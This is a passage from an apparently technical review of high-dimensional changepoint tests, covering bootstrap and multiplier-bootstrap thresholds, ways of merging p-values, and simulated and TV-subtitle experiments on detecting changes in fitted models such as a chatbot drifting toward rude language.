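If the model is wrong, the parameter count d may be misleading, and an effective dimension takes its place. Liu and Harchaoui show how this dimension depends on how quickly the eigenvalues of the score's variance and of the curvature decay. If w₁, …, w_d are the noise variances after scaling, the linear statistic has a standard deviation of √(2Σwᵢ²) instead of √(2d). A few directions with large variances can dominate this sum, in which case the linear test's requirement depends on those directions rather than on the number of parameters. Their theory covers softmax regression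 with bounded inputs, which is the kind of model a language model's last layer becomes when the earlier layers stay fixed.

Yan and colleagues relax the Gaussian assumptions the most. They allow correlated components and heavier tails, as long as the tails fall at least exponentially. But the dependence between components must fade exponentially with distance under some ordering, and the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix must stay between fixed bounds. The small neural network that Liu and colleagues timed had an ill-conditioned information matrix, which suggests that such bounds would be hard to guarantee for neural networks. Observations must also be independent over time, so they can't be consecutive words of a conversation.

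Yan and colleagues find that the limiting distribution is a poor approximation for moderate n and d, even when their conditions hold. Estimating each component's variance makes extreme values more common than a chi-squared distribution implies. Correlated components also tend to be extreme together, which affects a sum of the largest scores more than a single maximum, because several terms in the sum can come from the same cluster. Yan and colleagues correct for these two effects separately instead of relying on the limit.

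For a fitted model, the Gaussian theory gives good reason to run both kinds of test, but it is unreliable for predicting the exact signal strength at which either will work. An operator can measure that strength by changing a known number of parameters by a known amount in simulated data and recording how often each test raises an alarm.

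## Bootstrap thresholds and combined p-values

Simulation can also set the alarm thresholds. A Bonferroni correction needs only a formula, but it adds up the false alarm rates of thousands of overlapping comparisons as if no two ever raised a false alarm together. A bootstrap recomputes the final, maximised statistic on many artificial records in which nothing has changed, to estimate how large it gets by chance.

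### Recomputing the whole search

For the linear statistic, the procedure has four steps:

1. Fit the model to the whole record as if nothing had changed.
2. Generate an artificial record of the same length, either by simulating from the fitted model or by drawing observations at random from the real record.
3. Refit the model to the artificial record, compute the statistic at every split and keep the largest value.
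4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times. The threshold is the value that 5% of these maxima exceed.

The bootstrap takes only the maximum from each artificial record, however many neighbouring splits or overlapping subsets have large values together, so its threshold accounts for correlations that the Bonferroni correction leaves out. It also avoids relying on the far tail of the distribution, because the threshold is the value that one maximum in twenty exceeds. The Bonferroni threshold for ten parameters out of 100 relies on a chi-squared tail probability of about 10⁻²⁰.

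For the scan statistic, the simplest approach is to keep the Bonferroni thresholds Hₚ as weights and simulate a new cut-off to replace 1. If the right cut-off is 0.9, every threshold falls by a tenth. However, Bonferroni is far more conservative for subsets of ten parameters than for single ones, and scaling every threshold by the same factor doesn't correct that imbalance. An operator can correct it by simulating a separate threshold for each subset size, then adjusting the thresholds together until the allowed share of artificial records raises an alarm.

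A simulated threshold is uncertain. If it is set from 200 artificial records to give a 5% false alarm rate, the true rate typically differs from 5% by about 1.5 percentage points. With 1,000 records, the difference is about 0.7 points. Refitting takes most of the computing time. If training takes an hour, 1,000 refits take six weeks.

Refitting is unnecessary when the observations are independent and the fitted value θ̂ does not depend on their order. If nothing has changed, every ordering of the n scores is then equally likely. An operator can compute the scores once, shuffle them while keeping each paired with its observation's contribution to the information matrix, and recompute the statistic for each shuffled order. This gives the right false alarm rate even if the model is wrong. It fails for a network trained in a single sequential pass through the data, because the latest observations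 influence θ̂ more than the earliest.

An undetected change in the reference data raises the threshold because random draws mix observations from before and after the change, and the mixture varies more than either part. In a record of n observations, a change with signal strength δ in one parameter raises that parameter's variance by a fraction δ/n. For a signal strength of 40 and 1,000 observations, this is only 4%. The effect is greater if an operator sets thresholds once, from an old record, and keeps using them. If a parameter shifted by two standard deviations halfway through that record, its variance in the artificial records doubles, and a later change to it needs about twice the signal strength to raise an alarm.

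Simulating from the fitted model avoids most of this problem, because the simulation uses a single compromise value of θ and so produces records without a jump. But errors in the model then affect the threshold. If the model underestimates the noise, the simulated records will have too little noise and the threshold will be too low.

### The Gaussian multiplier bootstrap

Yu and Chen (2017), in *Finite Sample Change Point Inference and Identification for High-Dimensional Mean Vectors*, avoid both refitting and simulation from a model. They test for a change in the mean of a d-dimensional vector, using the scaled difference between the averages before and after each split s:

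Z(s) = √(s(n − s)/n) × (X̄₁ − X̄₂)

Their statistic is the largest absolute value of any component of Z(s) at any split, excluding a fixed number of splits at each end. It resembles a scan over single parameters, except that they do not divide each component by its standard deviation.

To find the threshold, they draw n independent standard Gaussian numbers e₁, …, eₙ, called multipliers, and compute

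Z\*(s) = √((n − s)/(ns)) × Σ eᵢ(Xᵢ − X̄₁) − √(s/(n(n − s))) × Σ eᵢ(Xᵢ − X̄₂)

The first sum runs over the observations up to s and the second over the rest. The largest absolute component of Z\*(s) over all splits s is one bootstrap value. Repeating the calculation with fresh multipliers gives more values, and their 95th percentile is the threshold.

Each multiplier applies to a whole vector, so components that are correlated in the data remain correlated in Z\*. Every split uses the same multipliers, which preserves the correlation between neighbouring splits. Subtracting a separate average on each side of the split removes the change from the residuals completely at the true changepoint, but some of it remains at other splits.

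For a fitted model, an operator could apply the multipliers to the scores at θ̂. This works when the test uses a single fit, but some models need more than one. *Simultaneous Change Point Detection and Identification for High Dimensional Linear Models* (Liu, Zhang and Liu, 2024) uses a multiplier bootstrap to test for changepoints in regressions with more coefficients than observations. The method fits a penalised regression on each side of every candidate split and corrects the bias that the penalty causes. The bootstrap needs no refits for the artificial data, but the original search still needs two fits per split.

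#### The guarantee and the measured error

Yu and Chen prove a bound for finite samples. If each component's noise has light enough tails and a variance that stays away from zero, the error in the false alarm rate is at most a constant times

(log⁷(nd)/m)^(1/6)

plus a small probability that the approximation fails, where m is the number of splits skipped at each end. The bound holds at every significance level, and it requires nothing about how the components depend on one another. It also lets d grow almost exponentially in a small power of n.

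The bound is useless as a numerical guarantee at ordinary sizes. With 500 observations, 600 components and m = 40, the expression is about 10, but an error in a probability cannot exceed 1. The expression falls below 1 only with more than 50 million skipped splits at each end.

The simulations are much more encouraging. Yu and Chen generated 1,000 records of that size for each of nine kinds of noise, using 200 bootstrap values per record. The nine kinds combined three noise distributions with three levels of correlation between components (independent, moderate and strong). The noise was Gaussian, heavy-tailed (a t distribution with six degrees of freedom) or Gaussian with a fifth of the vectors having twice the usual standard deviation. The largest gap between the intended and actual false alarm rates at any significance level ranged from 0.026 to 0.087. With 1,000 records, chance alone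 would produce a gap of nearly 0.03, so the best of these results are indistinguishable from perfect calibration. At an intended rate of 5%, the actual rates were between 1.5% and 4.4%, and were lowest for non-Gaussian noise. The test is therefore somewhat conservative and loses a little power.

Yu and Chen also applied the multiplier bootstrap to the likelihood-ratio statistic. For Gaussian means, this is half the linear statistic with an estimated covariance matrix. The largest gap was between 0.12 and 0.16 with ten components, but between 0.67 and 0.84 with 300, a failure they attribute to inverting a large estimated matrix. An operator pooling hundreds of parameters with only 500 observations should therefore avoid the full inverse or calibrate by shuffling.

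Yu and Chen prove that their own statistic detects sparse changes at the best possible rate, up to a constant factor, but they acknowledge that it falls short of the best rate for dense changes.

#### Heavier tails

A mean is sensitive to outliers, and some distributions have no mean. Yu and Chen (2019), in *A Robust Bootstrap Change Point Test for High-Dimensional Location Parameter*, therefore compare every pair of observations instead of comparing averages. For each component, their statistic can use only the sign of the earlier value minus the later one, so a huge difference counts no more than a small one. Positive and negative signs balance on average when there is no change, but a shift makes one sign more common among pairs that straddle the changepoint, which moves the total away from zero.

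This statistic doesn't search over splits, so it needs no trimming at the ends, and Yu and Chen expect its false alarm rate to be more accurate for that reason. However, it has less power against changes far from the middle of the record. A short calculation using plain differences instead of signs shows that the statistic keeps 75% of the signal strength for a change halfway through the record, but only 27% for a change after the first tenth. This is a serious drawback for monitoring, where the most recent changes matter most.

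### Formulas compared with simulation

Enikeeva and Harchaoui set their scan thresholds with a formula that contains a constant κ. In their 2013 proof, κ must exceed 2/(1 − log 2), or about 6.5, and they take 6.6. The size of this number comes from the inequality they use to bound the tail of a chi-squared variable, and it is far larger than the problem requires. The table compares their formula with exact chi-squared quantiles for 100 parameters, 1,000 observations and a 2.5% false alarm rate. All the thresholds share that rate equally among the 100 subset sizes, so the exact one for a single parameter is 36 instead of the 29 that Liu, Salmon and Harchaoui's weights give:

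| Parameters in the subset | κ = 6.6 | κ = 2 | Exact Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 138 | 43 | 36 |
| 10 | 328 | 106 | 118 |

With κ = 6.6, a change in one parameter needs a signal strength of about 138 for an even chance of detection, which explains why this choice performed poorly in the simulations. With κ = 2, the threshold for ten parameters is lower than the Bonferroni threshold. The lower threshold works in practice because the Bonferroni correction is very conservative for overlapping subsets.

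Thresholds from the formula with κ = 2 gave almost the same power as thresholds from simulation, except for the sparsest changes. The comparison used a record of 1,000 observations of 100 components, with a change halfway through. A well-chosen formula therefore loses little power when the noise is independent and Gaussian.

The formula can fail badly on other data. Yu and Chen ran the older test with κ = 6.6 on records of 500 observations and 600 components, aiming for a 5% false alarm rate. With independent Gaussian components, the rate was 11%, or 5.5% when they skipped 40 splits at each end. With moderately correlated components it was 92%, and with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair it was 99.8%. At that correlation, the sum of the 600 squares has a standard deviation of 679, whereas the test's assumption of independence implies 35.

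The false alarm rate was 100% on heavy-tailed and contaminated noise. This may be partly because those two kinds of noise had variances of 1.5 and 1.6, and the test relies on a known variance. A threshold estimated from the data would have adjusted to the larger variance and the correlation.

### Observations that depend on one another

Drawing single observations at random removes any correlation over time, so averages vary less in the artificial records than in the real one. Suppose each measurement equals half the previous one plus independent noise. The average of a long stretch then has three times the variance it would have if the measurements were independent. With one parameter and a split chosen in advance, a threshold set by ordinary resampling for a 5% false alarm rate would give about 26%.

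A block bootstrap keeps consecutive observations together. Yu and Chen divide the record into blocks of M observations and draw one multiplier per block instead of one per observation. They prove their theorem for independent observations and support the block version with simulations. In simulated records of 500 vectors, each depending on the one before, the block version's false alarm rate was slightly less accurate than for independent data and varied with the block size.

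The choice of M is a trade-off. In the example above, blocks of ten reproduce a variance of 2.6 instead of 3. Blocks of 50 reproduce 2.9, but a record of 1,000 observations contains only 20 of them. The error in the variance matters most for pooled statistics. With 100 parameters and blocks of ten, the linear statistic at one split averages about 300 in the real record and 260 in the artificial ones, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. With 10,000 parameters, the same error per parameter produces a difference of about 11 standard deviations.

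Long blocks also worsen contamination, because a shift moves every observation in a block in the same direction. With a signal strength of 40 in 1,000 observations, blocks of 50 can triple the apparent variance of the changed parameter, while single draws increase it by 4%.

The scores of a correct sequence model are uncorrelated over time, so in principle the bootstrap can resample them individually, but it must resample in blocks if a text model ignores the topic of conversation.

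Yu and Chen illustrate the difficulty, perhaps unintentionally, with the logarithms of 444 share prices over 503 trading days. Their statistic was 38.7, and the estimated changepoint was 12 September 2008, the last trading day before Lehman Brothers declared bankruptcy. The 5% threshold depended heavily on the block size:

| Block size in days | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 2.47 | 3.86 | 5.46 | 7.33 |

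The threshold grows roughly with the square root of the block size, as happens when the observations within a block move almost together, and it is still growing at ten days. The result is therefore good evidence that prices did not vary around one fixed level, but prices that wander without any abrupt change could also produce it. The same problem would affect a behaviour measure that drifts slowly and continuously.

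#### Correcting the statistic instead

Wang, Liu and Feng (2025), in *Adaptive Change Point Inference for High Dimensional Time Series with Temporal Dependence*, adjust the pooled statistic itself. They estimate how far correlation over time raises its average, subtract that amount, and divide the result by an estimate of its standard deviation that also accounts for this correlation. They then take the threshold from a limiting Gaussian process, which they simulate once.

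The simulations used 500 records for each of several settings, and each record had 400 or 800 observations of 250 or 500 components. Two older tests that assume independence raised a false alarm on every record when each observation depended on the previous two. The corrected pooled test had false alarm rates between 3.5% and 5.8%, against an intended 5%.

The correction succeeded under favourable conditions, because it covers the previous two or three observations, depending on the size of the record, and the simulated dependence went back exactly two. In a conversation that stays on one topic for hundreds of words, it would miss most of the dependence unless the operator extended it to cover more observations.

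#### Ignoring changes that are too small to matter

In long records, even a perfectly calibrated test can detect changes too small to matter. A shift of 0.02 standard deviations halfway through a million independent observations has a signal strength of 100, so it is easy to detect but probably irrelevant. Dette and Gösmann (2017), in *Relevant change points in high dimensional time series*, therefore test a different null hypothesis, that no component's mean has changed by more than a tolerance chosen in advance for that component.

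For each component, the test sums the squared, scaled differences over all splits to estimate the squared size of the change. It then subtracts the squared tolerance, standardises the result and takes the largest value over components. A block multiplier bootstrap improves the threshold in finite samples. The test becomes very conservative when few components are close to their tolerance, because the threshold allows for every component being exactly at its tolerance. An operator who wants positive evidence of stability can exchange the two hypotheses, which limits the probability of declaring a system stable when some component has changed by more than its tolerance.

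### Between the sum and the maximum

The linear statistic pools every component, and the statistic of Yu and Chen keeps only the largest. The L_q norm connects the two. For a list of numbers x₁, …, x_d it is

(|x₁|^q + … + |x_d|^q)^(1/q)

With q = 2 this is the ordinary length of a vector. As q increases, the largest entries count for more, and in the limit of infinite q only the largest one counts. The following table compares two changes in 100 components that have the same length:

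| Change | q = 1 | q = 2 | q = 4 | q = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One component by 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All 100 components by 0.5 | 50 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

Wang and colleagues describe a 2020 method by Bin Liu and co-authors that computes such statistics for q = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and infinity and takes the smallest of the six p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the observed one when nothing has changed. The method can also restrict each sum to a fixed number of the largest components. With q = 2 and independent components, this gives the same kind of statistic as a scan over subsets of that size.

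When nothing has changed, the smallest of six p-values still falls below 5% more than 5% of the time, so it needs its own threshold. A Bonferroni correction would divide α by six, which is stricter than necessary because neighbouring values of q give similar results. It is better to compute all six statistics on every artificial record and set the threshold from the distribution of the smallest p-value. This adds little computation, because generating and processing the records usually takes most of the time.

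Yan and colleagues' upper L-statistics keep q = 2 and vary how many of the largest components to add. Their thresholds are analytic, so an operator needs no artificial records. In the earlier example, a change shifts the scaled scores of 50 of 10,000 parameters by 2.5 each and raises the linear statistic by 2.2 standard deviations. By our calculation, the same change raises the sum of the 1,000 largest squares by about 3.1 standard deviations and the sum of the 100 largest by about 4.1. Any number of terms between 100 and 1,000 improves on full pooling here. A record correlated over time would still need blocks or a similar correction.

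### Merging two p-values

The combined test compares each p-value with its own share of α, so it does not use the extra evidence from having two moderately small p-values instead of one. Two older rules use both values together.

Fisher's rule adds up their logarithms. If the p-values p₁ and p₂ are independent and nothing has changed, −2(log p₁ + log p₂) has a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, which gives a single merged p-value. Cauchy's rule averages transformed p-values:

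T = ½ tan(π(½ − p₁)) + ½ tan(π(½ − p₂))

When nothing has changed, each tangent has a standard Cauchy distribution, and so does their average, T, if the two are independent. The merged p-value is ½ − arctan(T)/π. The table compares the rules with Bonferroni, whose merged p-value is twice the smaller of the two p-values.

| p₁ and p₂ | Bonferroni | Cauchy | Fisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 and 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
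| 0.01 and 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.031 |
| 0.01 and 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.056 |

Fisher's rule works best when both tests give small p-values. Cauchy's rule depends mainly on the smaller p-value, but a p-value close to 1 produces a large negative tangent that can cancel strong evidence from the other test.

Suppose the two tests are independent, the evidence in each is roughly Gaussian, and each alone would detect a change half the time at the 2.5% level. Bonferroni then detects the change 75% of the time, Cauchy's rule about 80% and Fisher's about 85%. If instead one test alone would detect the change 80% of the time and the other provides no evidence, Bonferroni and Cauchy's rule stay at about 80% and Fisher's falls to 78%. Merging therefore helps most with changes of intermediate sparsity, for which both tests provide some evidence.

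For very sparse or very dense changes, a merging rule gains almost nothing over dividing α, and simulating the thresholds helps far more.

#### Why the two p-values are nearly independent

Fisher's rule is exact only for independent p-values, but both tests use the same data. According to Wang and colleagues, Wang and Feng solved this problem in 2023 by proving that a sum of squares over all components and splits becomes independent of the largest single component as the record and the number of components grow. They then merged the two p-values with a Fisher-type rule.

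The maximum depends on a few extreme components, which contribute little to a large enough sum. The correlation between components must be weak, because a strong common factor would move the sum and the maximum together.

The sum of squares and the largest square become independent slowly as the number of components grows. For independent Gaussian components at a single split, their correlation is about 0.5 with 100 components and 0.1 with 10,000. Positive correlation makes Fisher's rule raise too many false alarms. If the two p-values are always identical, Fisher's rule at the 5% level has a false alarm rate of 9.3%. Cauchy's rule still gives exactly 5%, because the average of two identical tangents is the same tangent. This is a good reason to prefer Cauchy's rule for models with a few hundred monitored parameters.

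#### Dependent and heavy-tailed data

Wang and colleagues extend the independence result to data correlated over time. They use the maximum of the pooled statistic over splits instead of its sum, and merge the p-values with Cauchy's rule. The merged tests had false alarm rates between 3.9% and 6.6% with dependent Gaussian noise. The rates were slightly too high, between 5.4% and 7.3%, with heavier-tailed noise (a t distribution with four degrees of freedom). The tests based on the largest component were too cautious under Gaussian noise, with rates between 0.8% and 3.8%.

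The power comparison used 400 dependent observations of 500 components and spread a change of fixed total size over 1 to 50 of them. The maximum had more power when few components changed, and the pooled statistic had more when many did. The merged tests had the highest or nearly the highest power throughout and did especially well when the number of changed components was intermediate, which agrees with the calculation above.

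They also tested 1,555 share prices over 470 weeks, this time using weekly returns. The pooled test gave a p-value of 0.0057, and one of the two maximum tests gave 0.0045. Cauchy's rule combines these into 0.005, while Bonferroni's rule would give 0.009 and Fisher's 0.0003. Two earlier tests designed for dependent data gave 0.24 and 0.84. The pooled test placed the change in February 2021, but the maximum tests placed it in June 2022 and March 2023, so the record may well contain several changes.

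Wang and colleagues argue that merging the p-values is at least as powerful as giving each test half of α. Their argument assumes that Cauchy's rule is never worse than acting on the smaller p-value, but the pair 0.01 and 0.99 is a counterexample. The assumption is reasonable on average, but a conservative test produces large p-values more often than it should, and these can cancel out a small p-value from the other test.

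For heavy-tailed data, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Spatial-Sign based High dimensional Change Point Inference*, replace each observation with its spatial sign. They subtract a central value, put the components on a common scale and divide the vector by its length. This leaves only its direction, so an extremely large observation has no more influence than the others. Their pooled statistic uses these directions, and their maximum uses differences between medians. They prove that the two statistics become independent and combine their p-values with Fisher's rule. The theory requires independent observations with symmetric noise, and the power analysis covers only weak changes because a strong change destroys the symmetry. The method is attractive for monitoring neural network gradients, which can vary greatly in length, but it would miss a change that affects only their length.

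#### Calibrating the merged test by shuffling

A distribution can also change without any change in its mean or covariance. Zhao and Feng (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection and Inference for High-Dimensional Distributions*, use ranks to detect such changes. For each component and possible split, they compare the distribution of ranks before and after the split, giving extra weight to the tails. One statistic averages this evidence over components, and another takes the maximum. The two statistics are independent in the limit if the components are weakly dependent, but they found that thresholds from this limit can be noticeably wrong for records of moderate length.

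They therefore shuffle the order of the observations, keeping each vector whole, and recompute both maximised statistics for each shuffle. They rank the real record and all the shuffled ones together on each statistic, which gives every ordering two p-values, and combine each pair into one score with Cauchy's rule. The final p-value is the share of orderings, including the real one, whose combined score is at least as high as that of the real record. With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 0.005.

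Every ordering goes through the same calculation, so the false alarm rate stays within α however strongly the two statistics depend on each other, and whatever the correlation and tails of the components. An operator could calibrate the linear and scan tests in the same way, by shuffling scores, without dividing α or relying on a limit. The method requires only that every order of the observations is equally likely when nothing has changed. Consecutive words in a chat violate this condition, but an operator can often come close to meeting it by treating each conversation as one observation.

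## Experiments on models with known changes

Simulated data are a good check on the combined test because the experimenter knows which parameters changed and when. Liu and colleagues simulated a linear model, hidden Markov models, a text topic model and time series. For each, they generated the first half of the record from one parameter value and the second half from another, repeated this 200 times and counted the alarms. They allowed a 5% false alarm rate, split equally between the linear and scan tests. With 200 repetitions, a measured power near 50% has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, so a small difference in power is weak evidence that one test is better than another.

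### A linear model with 101 parameters

In the linear model, which had 101 parameters and 1,000 observations, Liu and colleagues added the same amount δ to either one parameter or 20. The scan covered subsets of up to ten parameters. For comparison, they also tried three simpler statistics, the L1, L2 and L∞ norms of the score. Suitably scaled, the L2 norm gives the linear test, and the L∞ norm gives a scan over single parameters.

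When one parameter changed, the combined test and the L∞ norm had similar power, and both did much better than the L1 and L2 norms. When 20 parameters changed, the L∞ norm was the weakest of the four. The combined test was close to the best in both settings, as the theory predicts.

All four tests did better with 20 changed parameters than with one. But the comparison keeps δ fixed, and 20 changes of size δ have 20 times the total signal strength of one, so the result doesn't mean that dense changes are easier to detect. If the inputs are independent and have the same variance as the noise, we calculate from the Bonferroni thresholds that the scan needs a δ of about 0.34 to detect a change in one parameter half the time, while the linear test needs about 0.12 to detect a change in 20 parameters half the time.

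The experiment also leaves out the cases where searching subsets should help most. Checking parameters one at a time is enough when only one changes, and pooling works well when 20 of 101 change. A test using both the L2 and L∞ norms might have matched the combined test in both settings. Changing about five parameters would have better tested whether searching larger subsets is worth the extra computation.

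With Bonferroni thresholds, the false alarm rate was well below 5%. With bootstrap thresholds it was about 6.5%, both in the runs for one changed parameter and in those for 20. Both figures estimate the same rate, because the number of changed parameters makes no difference when the size of the change is zero. If the runs used separate data, together they produced about 26 false alarms in 400 records, compared with an average of 20 for a perfectly calibrated test. Such a test would produce at least 26 about one time in ten, so this is only weak evidence that the bootstrap thresholds are slightly too lenient.

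### Hidden Markov models

Liu and colleagues used hidden Markov models in which a system moved between three or seven unobserved states. The observations in each state were Gaussian, with means one unit apart and standard deviations of at most 0.1, so an observation almost always revealed the system's state. This made the models easier to fit than most hidden Markov models.

The change moved some probability from one transition to another. Each row of the transition matrix must add up to one, so the last entry in a row isn't a free parameter, and the change affected only one free parameter. The model with three states had six free transition probabilities, and the model with seven had 42.

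With three states, the linear, scan and combined tests had almost identical power. With seven, the scan and combined tests did better than the linear test. We can check this against the thresholds. For 1,000 observations and a 2.5% false alarm rate for each test, these are the signal strengths needed to detect a change in one parameter half the time:

| Transition parameters | Linear test | Scan test |
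|---|---|---|
| 6 | 26 | 24 |
| 42 | 49 | 28 |

The scan's advantage was negligible with six parameters but already large with 42. Power also rose with the length of the record in both models. This is useful evidence because these observations depend on one another, and Liu and colleagues' proof that power approaches 1 covers only independent observations.

### A text topic model that raised too many false alarms

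The text topic model is a hidden Markov model in which every word belongs to exactly one hidden state. One parameter changed in each of two versions, one with three states and six words and the other with seven states and 20 words. In the smaller version, false alarms were rare and power rose with the length of the record. For the larger version, Liu and colleagues describe the false alarm rate as "out of control" for the shortest records, but it improved as the records got longer.

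For the larger version, Liu and colleagues used records of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 observations. By our count this version has about 55 free parameters, so even the shortest record had about 180 observations per parameter, compared with ten in the linear model. The ratio of observations to parameters is therefore a poor guide to whether the thresholds can be trusted.

Rare events are one possible cause of the false alarms. The test measures information by the curvature of the log-likelihood in each part of the record, and this measure can be far too low if an event is missing from one part. Suppose an event has a probability of 0.1% and doesn't occur in the last 1,000 of 10,000 observations, which happens 37% of the time. The squared score for a split at that point would be about 1.1 if scaled by the expected information. But the test divides by the curvature in the last part, which is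 tiny when the event is absent, so the statistic is about 1,000 and is certain to raise an alarm. With 30,000 observations, the event is absent from the last tenth only 5% of the time, so this kind of false alarm becomes rarer as records get longer, which matches the results.

Another possible cause is that the model's fitting method, which estimates each word's state from the data, had too little data and put some words in the wrong state. The likelihood would then be wrong even if nothing had changed. Liu and colleagues don't say which cause was responsible. The hidden Markov models with Gaussian observations would have avoided both problems, because their states were easy to identify and every transition had a probability of at least about 5%.

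### The time-series failure

The worst results came from two autoregressive moving-average (ARMA) models, which predict each value in a series from a weighted sum of earlier values and earlier random errors. One model had three autoregressive coefficients (the weights on earlier values) and two moving-average coefficients (the weights on earlier errors). The other had six autoregressive and five moving-average coefficients. The simulated change affected all the autoregressive coefficients and none of the moving-average ones.

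The scan test worked fairly well, but the linear and combined tests had extremely high false alarm rates, which rose further with longer records. Longer records normally make parameter estimates more accurate, so Liu and colleagues concluded that inaccurate estimates weren't the cause. They attributed the false alarms to an ill-conditioned information matrix. The matrix was ill-conditioned because derivatives with respect to the autoregressive coefficients were much larger than those with respect to the moving-average coefficients. The scan largely avoided the problem because it inverts only small blocks of the matrix.

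To check this diagnosis, they repeated the experiment but tested only the autoregressive coefficients. All three tests then controlled their false alarm rates. The linear and combined tests had slightly more power than the scan, which makes sense because every tested coefficient had changed.

#### Why more data made it worse

The diagnosis is plausible but incomplete. In exact arithmetic, the linear statistic does not depend on the scale of each parameter, so differences in scale can affect it only through numerical error. Rescaling the parameters before inverting the matrix would remove this source of error without excluding any of them.

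The two kinds of coefficient in an ARMA model can also nearly cancel, which rescaling can't fix. With one coefficient of each kind, set to 0.8 and −0.7, the two score components have a correlation of 0.97. At 0.8 and −0.8, the effects cancel exactly and the series is pure noise. Liu and colleagues generated both sets of coefficients in a similar way, so some near-cancellation is likely.

Near-cancellation makes the log-likelihood almost flat in some directions, and fitting algorithms converge slowly along them. If the algorithm stops short of the maximum, the linear statistic for a split halfway through the record increases, on average, by the square of the remaining distance in standard errors. Standard errors shrink as the record grows, so a distance of two standard errors in a record of 1,000 observations becomes 20 in a record of 100,000, and the increase in the statistic goes from about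 4 to about 400.

This would explain why the false alarms got worse with more data and why the scan was unaffected, since an error in a flat direction barely affects any single component of the score. This explanation is our hypothesis, not a finding of Liu and colleagues. An operator can easily check any fitted model for the problem before testing by confirming that the total score over the whole record, divided by its standard deviation, is very close to zero.

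#### Other repairs

Testing only some of the parameters can miss a change in the others, and it requires knowing which parameters to leave out. Zhang and colleagues suggest this approach for very large models, but they also describe two ways to keep all the parameters. One is to add a small constant to every diagonal entry of the matrix before inverting it. The other is to drop the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. They prefer the constant because it keeps every direction in the test, and in their examples they choose the smallest constant that makes the largest eigenvalue at most 10,000 times the smallest.

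The constant makes the test almost insensitive to change in the directions with the smallest eigenvalues. If the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the constant is 0.0001, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.000001 keeps only about 1% of its original weight. The statistic also no longer has a chi-squared distribution, so the operator has to set the threshold by simulation or resampling.

### Television subtitles

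For an experiment on real data, Liu and colleagues collected subtitles from the first two seasons of four television shows. They classed *Friends* and *Modern Family* as polite, and *The Sopranos* and *Deadwood* as rude. They joined each of the eight seasons to every season, including itself, in both orders, which gave 64 records. Half contained a shift between polite and rude dialogue.

They trained a separate topic model on each record, using that record's vocabulary. The number of hidden states was the square root of a hundredth of the record's length, so the model for a 40,000-word record would have 20 states. They then ran the linear and scan tests separately, each at the full false alarm rate.

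Both tests raised an alarm for all 32 records with a shift in rudeness. The linear test also raised an alarm for 27 of the 32 records without a shift, and the scan test for 11. Liu and colleagues count these as false alarms. They expected many from the linear test because it can also detect other differences, such as a change in the topic of conversation. They call the scan test's results promising and attribute them to its use of sparsity, which doesn't require knowing in advance which parameters are related to rudeness.

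Grouping the scan test's results by the kind of pair gives a clearer picture:

| Seasons in the record | Records | Scan alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One from a polite show, one from a rude show | 32 | 32 |
| From both rude shows | 8 | 8 |
| From both polite shows | 8 | 2 |
| Different seasons of the same show | 8 | 1 |
| The same season twice | 8 | 0 |

The scan test raised an alarm for every record that joined *The Sopranos* to *Deadwood*. The first is about gangsters in modern New Jersey and the second is set in an 1870s mining camp, so their dialogue differs in many ways besides how rude it is. The only pair of different shows that usually raised no alarm was *Friends* and *Modern Family*, both modern American sitcoms. The scan could therefore be detecting differences in genre or vocabulary instead of rudeness, and the results fit either explanation equally well. Four shows give only six pairs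 of different shows, too few to separate these explanations.

Liu and colleagues emphasise that the scan had only two false alarms among the 16 records that began with a polite show and had no shift, which is the case that matters most for a chatbot that starts out polite. However, both alarms came from the same two seasons, in opposite orders. The statistic at the point where the seasons meet is almost the same in either order, so the alarms are closer to one result than two. For the same reason, the 64 records contain much less evidence than 64 independent records would.

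The first two seasons of *Deadwood* are an exception, because the scan raised an alarm when the first season came first but not when the order was reversed. That alarm probably came from a split within one season or a difference between the two fitted models, so it is poor evidence of a change between the seasons.

#### Are these false alarms?

Most of these false alarms correctly detected a change in the model, but Liu and colleagues counted them as false because their scoring accepted only undesirable changes. Two shows use different words, so the word probabilities in a topic model change from one to the other whether or not the level of rudeness does.

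Differences between seasons can't explain all of the linear test's alarms. Only 24 of the 32 records without a shift contained two different seasons, so at least three of the test's 27 alarms on these records came from a season joined to itself. The two halves of such a record are identical, so the late score at the midpoint is almost exactly zero and the alarm must have come from another split. Plots and characters vary from episode to episode, which could be a real change in the model's parameters. The topic model also ignores how long a conversation stays on one subject, so its scores may vary more than the test assumes. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations.

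A record without any change would help measure the false alarm rate on real dialogue. For example, someone could shuffle the scenes of one season many times and count the alarms. To test for rudeness alone, they could make the language ruder in the second half of one script and leave the plot and characters the same. Liu and colleagues also don't report which parameters the scan selected for the subtitles. If these were mostly the probabilities of swear words, that would be much better evidence that the scan had found the change they were looking for.

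For an operator who cares only about rudeness, an irrelevant detection is little better in practice than a false alarm. If one comparison in 20 involved a shift in rudeness and the rates in this experiment applied, only 6% of the linear test's alarms and 13% of the scan's would be about rudeness. The operator would have to investigate the other alarms too, or monitor quantities more closely related to rudeness than the parameters of a topic model.

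### What the experiments leave out

The largest simulated model had 101 parameters. The subtitle models were probably larger because of their vocabularies, but nobody knew which of their parameters had changed. Liu and colleagues used a neural network only to measure computing time, so their results don't show whether the test works on neural networks.

Every simulated change was abrupt and happened halfway through the record, where changes are easiest to detect. In a record of 1,000 observations, a change 100 observations from either end must be about 1.7 times as large as one at the midpoint to have the same signal strength. The experiments didn't cover gradual change, several changes in one record, or live use, in which a test runs repeatedly while a model keeps learning. The data also didn't include Tay's conversations, which motivated the work.

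The comparisons are also narrow. The three norms in the linear model use the same scores as the combined test, so they show the value of combining statistics but not of using scores. Comparisons with likelihood-ratio tests and monitors of a model's error rate would have addressed this. Liu and colleagues' code is public, so others can more easily add these comparisons.

### Later work

Later research has mostly monitored scores without pairing a linear test with a scan. *Sequential Change Point Detection via Denoising Score Matching* (2025) also uses "score" in a different sense, to mean the gradient of the log-density with respect to the data instead of the parameters, so its results aren't evidence about the combined test.

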